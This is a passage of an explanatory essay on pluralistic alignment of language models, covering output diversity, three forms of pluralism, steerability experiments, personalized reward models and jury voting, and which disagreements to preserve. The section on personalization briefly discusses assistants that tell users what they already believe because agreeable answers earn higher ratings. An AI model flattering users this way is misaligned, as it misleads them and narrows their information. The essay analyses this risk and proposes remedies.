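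*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring selected layers of a tuned model to their pretrained state also recovers diversity on three tasks. Prompting can improve the data used for later training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics questions, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on three mathematics tests when the questions came from verbalized sampling, compared with 30.6% when they came from direct requests.

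### Three forms of pluralism

More varied answers are useful only if the right ones reach the right people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) summarizes three ways, proposed by Sorensen and colleagues, for a model to serve people who disagree. Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. (The Overton window is the range of opinions acceptable in public debate.) Steerable pluralism means that a user or company can set the perspective the model answers from. Distributional pluralism means that the model's answers reflect how common each view is in a population.

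Suppose 60% of a city's residents favour banning cars from its centre. An Overton answer would set out the main arguments on both sides. A steerable model would argue from a shopkeeper's point of view if asked. A distributional model would back the ban in 60% of conversations and oppose it in the rest.

#### Testing steerability

A model can be steered toward a view only if it can still express that view. Dierking and colleagues tested whether models keep this ability when trained toward one side of a cultural value. They instructed each model to answer an everyday question according to one side, then the other, and counted the question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 were all highly steerable at first, but as training continued, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer whichever side the instruction named. The decline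 came later when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two options.

The models failed mostly because they could no longer tell which of the two answers expressed the requested view. They rarely identified the right answer and then refused to give it. Further training on that identification task alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the models' usual answers mostly unchanged. A company could therefore keep one default and still let users reach other views, but it may need to train for this deliberately. The experiment pushed models hard toward one side, so ordinary training, which mixes many goals, may reduce steerability less.

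#### Testing proportional answers

Matching a population's answers is harder on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice surveys. Jo trained a small Llama model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each answered by 100 people. When asked to name something people read besides books, for example, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Jo measured the gap between the model's answers and people's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Training reduced the gap on new questions by only 0.07, to 0.67. For about a fifth of those questions, none of the model's answers matched any that people had given. The trained model also lost some of its ability to write creatively, so training a model to match people on one task can make it worse at others.

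A developer can also directly choose the proportions of different perspectives in a model's answers. Dierking and colleagues propose a training method in which a judge model identifies the perspective of each answer, and training raises the reward while keeping the mix of perspectives close to a target. The target need not match public opinion, so a developer could ask for equal shares on a contested question.

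### Reward models for individual users

Personalization automates steering by learning what each user likes. Training a separate reward model for everyone would take far too much data, so the method that Freedman describes builds each person's reward from a few shared parts:

r_n(y) = w_n1 · v_1(y) + w_n2 · v_2(y) + … + w_nK · v_K(y)

Each v is a scoring function learned from everyone's comparisons, and each w is a weight for person n. Training uses the usual Bradley–Terry formula, but the data include who made each choice.

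Suppose one function measures how much an answer helps with paying for college, and another measures how much it helps with choosing a course. An answer about the Pell Grant scores 2 and 0, and an answer about courses scores 0 and 2. For a student with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards are 1.8 and 0.2, so the model predicts that she will choose the grant answer 83% of the time. For a student with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.6, and the predicted chance of choosing the grant answer is 23%. In practice, the functions seldom have such clear meanings. Freedman cites work showing that ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights.

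The method removes the averaging that hurts low-income students, but only if their choices show what they need. A student who has never heard of the grant may pick the answer about courses ten times in a row.

Freedman instead uses the personal reward models as a jury. A language model writes varied candidate answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a vote selects one answer for everybody. Freedman chose instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-choice votes, because near-duplicates should not change the outcome. The vote makes the aggregation rule visible and easy to change, but a minority can still lose the vote. Freedman demonstrated the system only with simulated jurors, whose moral views were meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

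### A fact, a novel and a moral question

The best form of pluralism depends on the question. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, 2025) argues that the apparent conflict between diversity and quality may come from defining both without regard to the task. The table shows how the three forms apply to different kinds of question.

| | Does the measles vaccine cause autism? | Which novel should I read next? | Should assisted dying be legal? |
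|---|---|---|---|
| Covering reasonable views | No, with the evidence | A short, varied list | The main arguments on each side |
| Following a requested perspective | An account of why some people believe it, with the evidence against | A novel that suits the reader | The best case for the requested view |
| Sampling in proportion | A false answer for some users | Different novels for different readers | A one-sided verdict chosen by chance |

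Proportional sampling is wrong for the vaccine question because if one person in ten believed the claim, one user in ten would receive false medical advice. When experts are uncertain about a fact, every answer should include that uncertainty.

Sampling works well for recommending novels. A reader who gets an unusual recommendation loses little, and across many readers a wider range of books gets read. Personalization also has few drawbacks here, provided that readers sometimes get recommendations outside their habits.

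Assisted dying is the hardest case for sampling. Two sisters who ask the same assistant about their father's wishes could get opposite verdicts and have no way to find out why. Describing both sides avoids this, but giving them equal space can make a fringe view look popular. The answer could include a rough estimate of how many people hold each view, since tuned models are better at estimating the spread of opinion than at reproducing it in their own answers.

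#### The objection that sampling is arbitrary

As in the sisters' case, a random draw may be fair to groups, but it chooses each user's single answer without regard to that user's needs. In the Pell Grant example, always giving the majority's content satisfies 80% of users. Sampling in proportion satisfies only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), because most people who need the grant information still miss it and some who don't need it receive it. An answer that briefly includes both could satisfy everyone and would be only a few lines longer.

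Defenders of sampling can reply that always giving the majority's answer takes no more account of a minority user's needs than sampling does, and leaves that user no chance of getting a suitable answer. This is a good reason to sample when there is room for only one answer, as with a joke or a picture. When there is room for several, showing them is usually better. If users can also ask for another answer, a poor draw does them little harm.

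#### The objection that personalization isolates people

A model that learns each user's politics might give everyone arguments for what they already believe. People give higher ratings to assistants that agree with them, so users' ratings would reinforce this behavior.

One reply distinguishes what users request from what the model infers about them. Someone who asks for the conservative case on taxation knows that it is one side of an argument, but they may take the same answer for a neutral account if the model gave it after guessing their politics. A company could personalize tone, examples and level of detail but keep the facts and the main opposing arguments the same for everyone. Personalization doesn't necessarily isolate people either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary assistant leaned toward each user's side and still brought people's decisions closer together,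 apparently because it gave them new information.

### Which disagreements to preserve

Some minority answers are false or dangerous, and a method that protects every minority answer would protect those too. Popularity is a poor way to decide which answers to exclude, because a majority can also be wrong. It is better to ask whether evidence settles the question and whether acting on the answer would seriously harm someone. A model should not give instructions for poisoning a neighbour, for example, even if many raters like them.

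Many questions mix facts with values. Two parents can agree that the measles vaccine is safe and still disagree about whether schools should require it, because they weigh parental choice and public health differently. A model can give both parents the same evidence and vary only how it presents the arguments about values. A developer who doesn't separate facts from values might suppress the disagreement about school rules along with the myth that the vaccine causes autism, or preserve both.

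Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and that person may be wrong. Freedman imagines that the researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 had succeeded in building AI, and that people had used it ever since with the values of that time. Many of those values now look repressive, and such a system would have made them harder to change. This is a strong reason not to exclude a moral view merely because few people hold it. Freedman proposes collecting new comparisons from time to time and adding the new participants to the jury. The shared scoring functions stay fixed, so each update needs only a small set of comparisons, but the jury might miss a new moral concern that none of the old functions can express.
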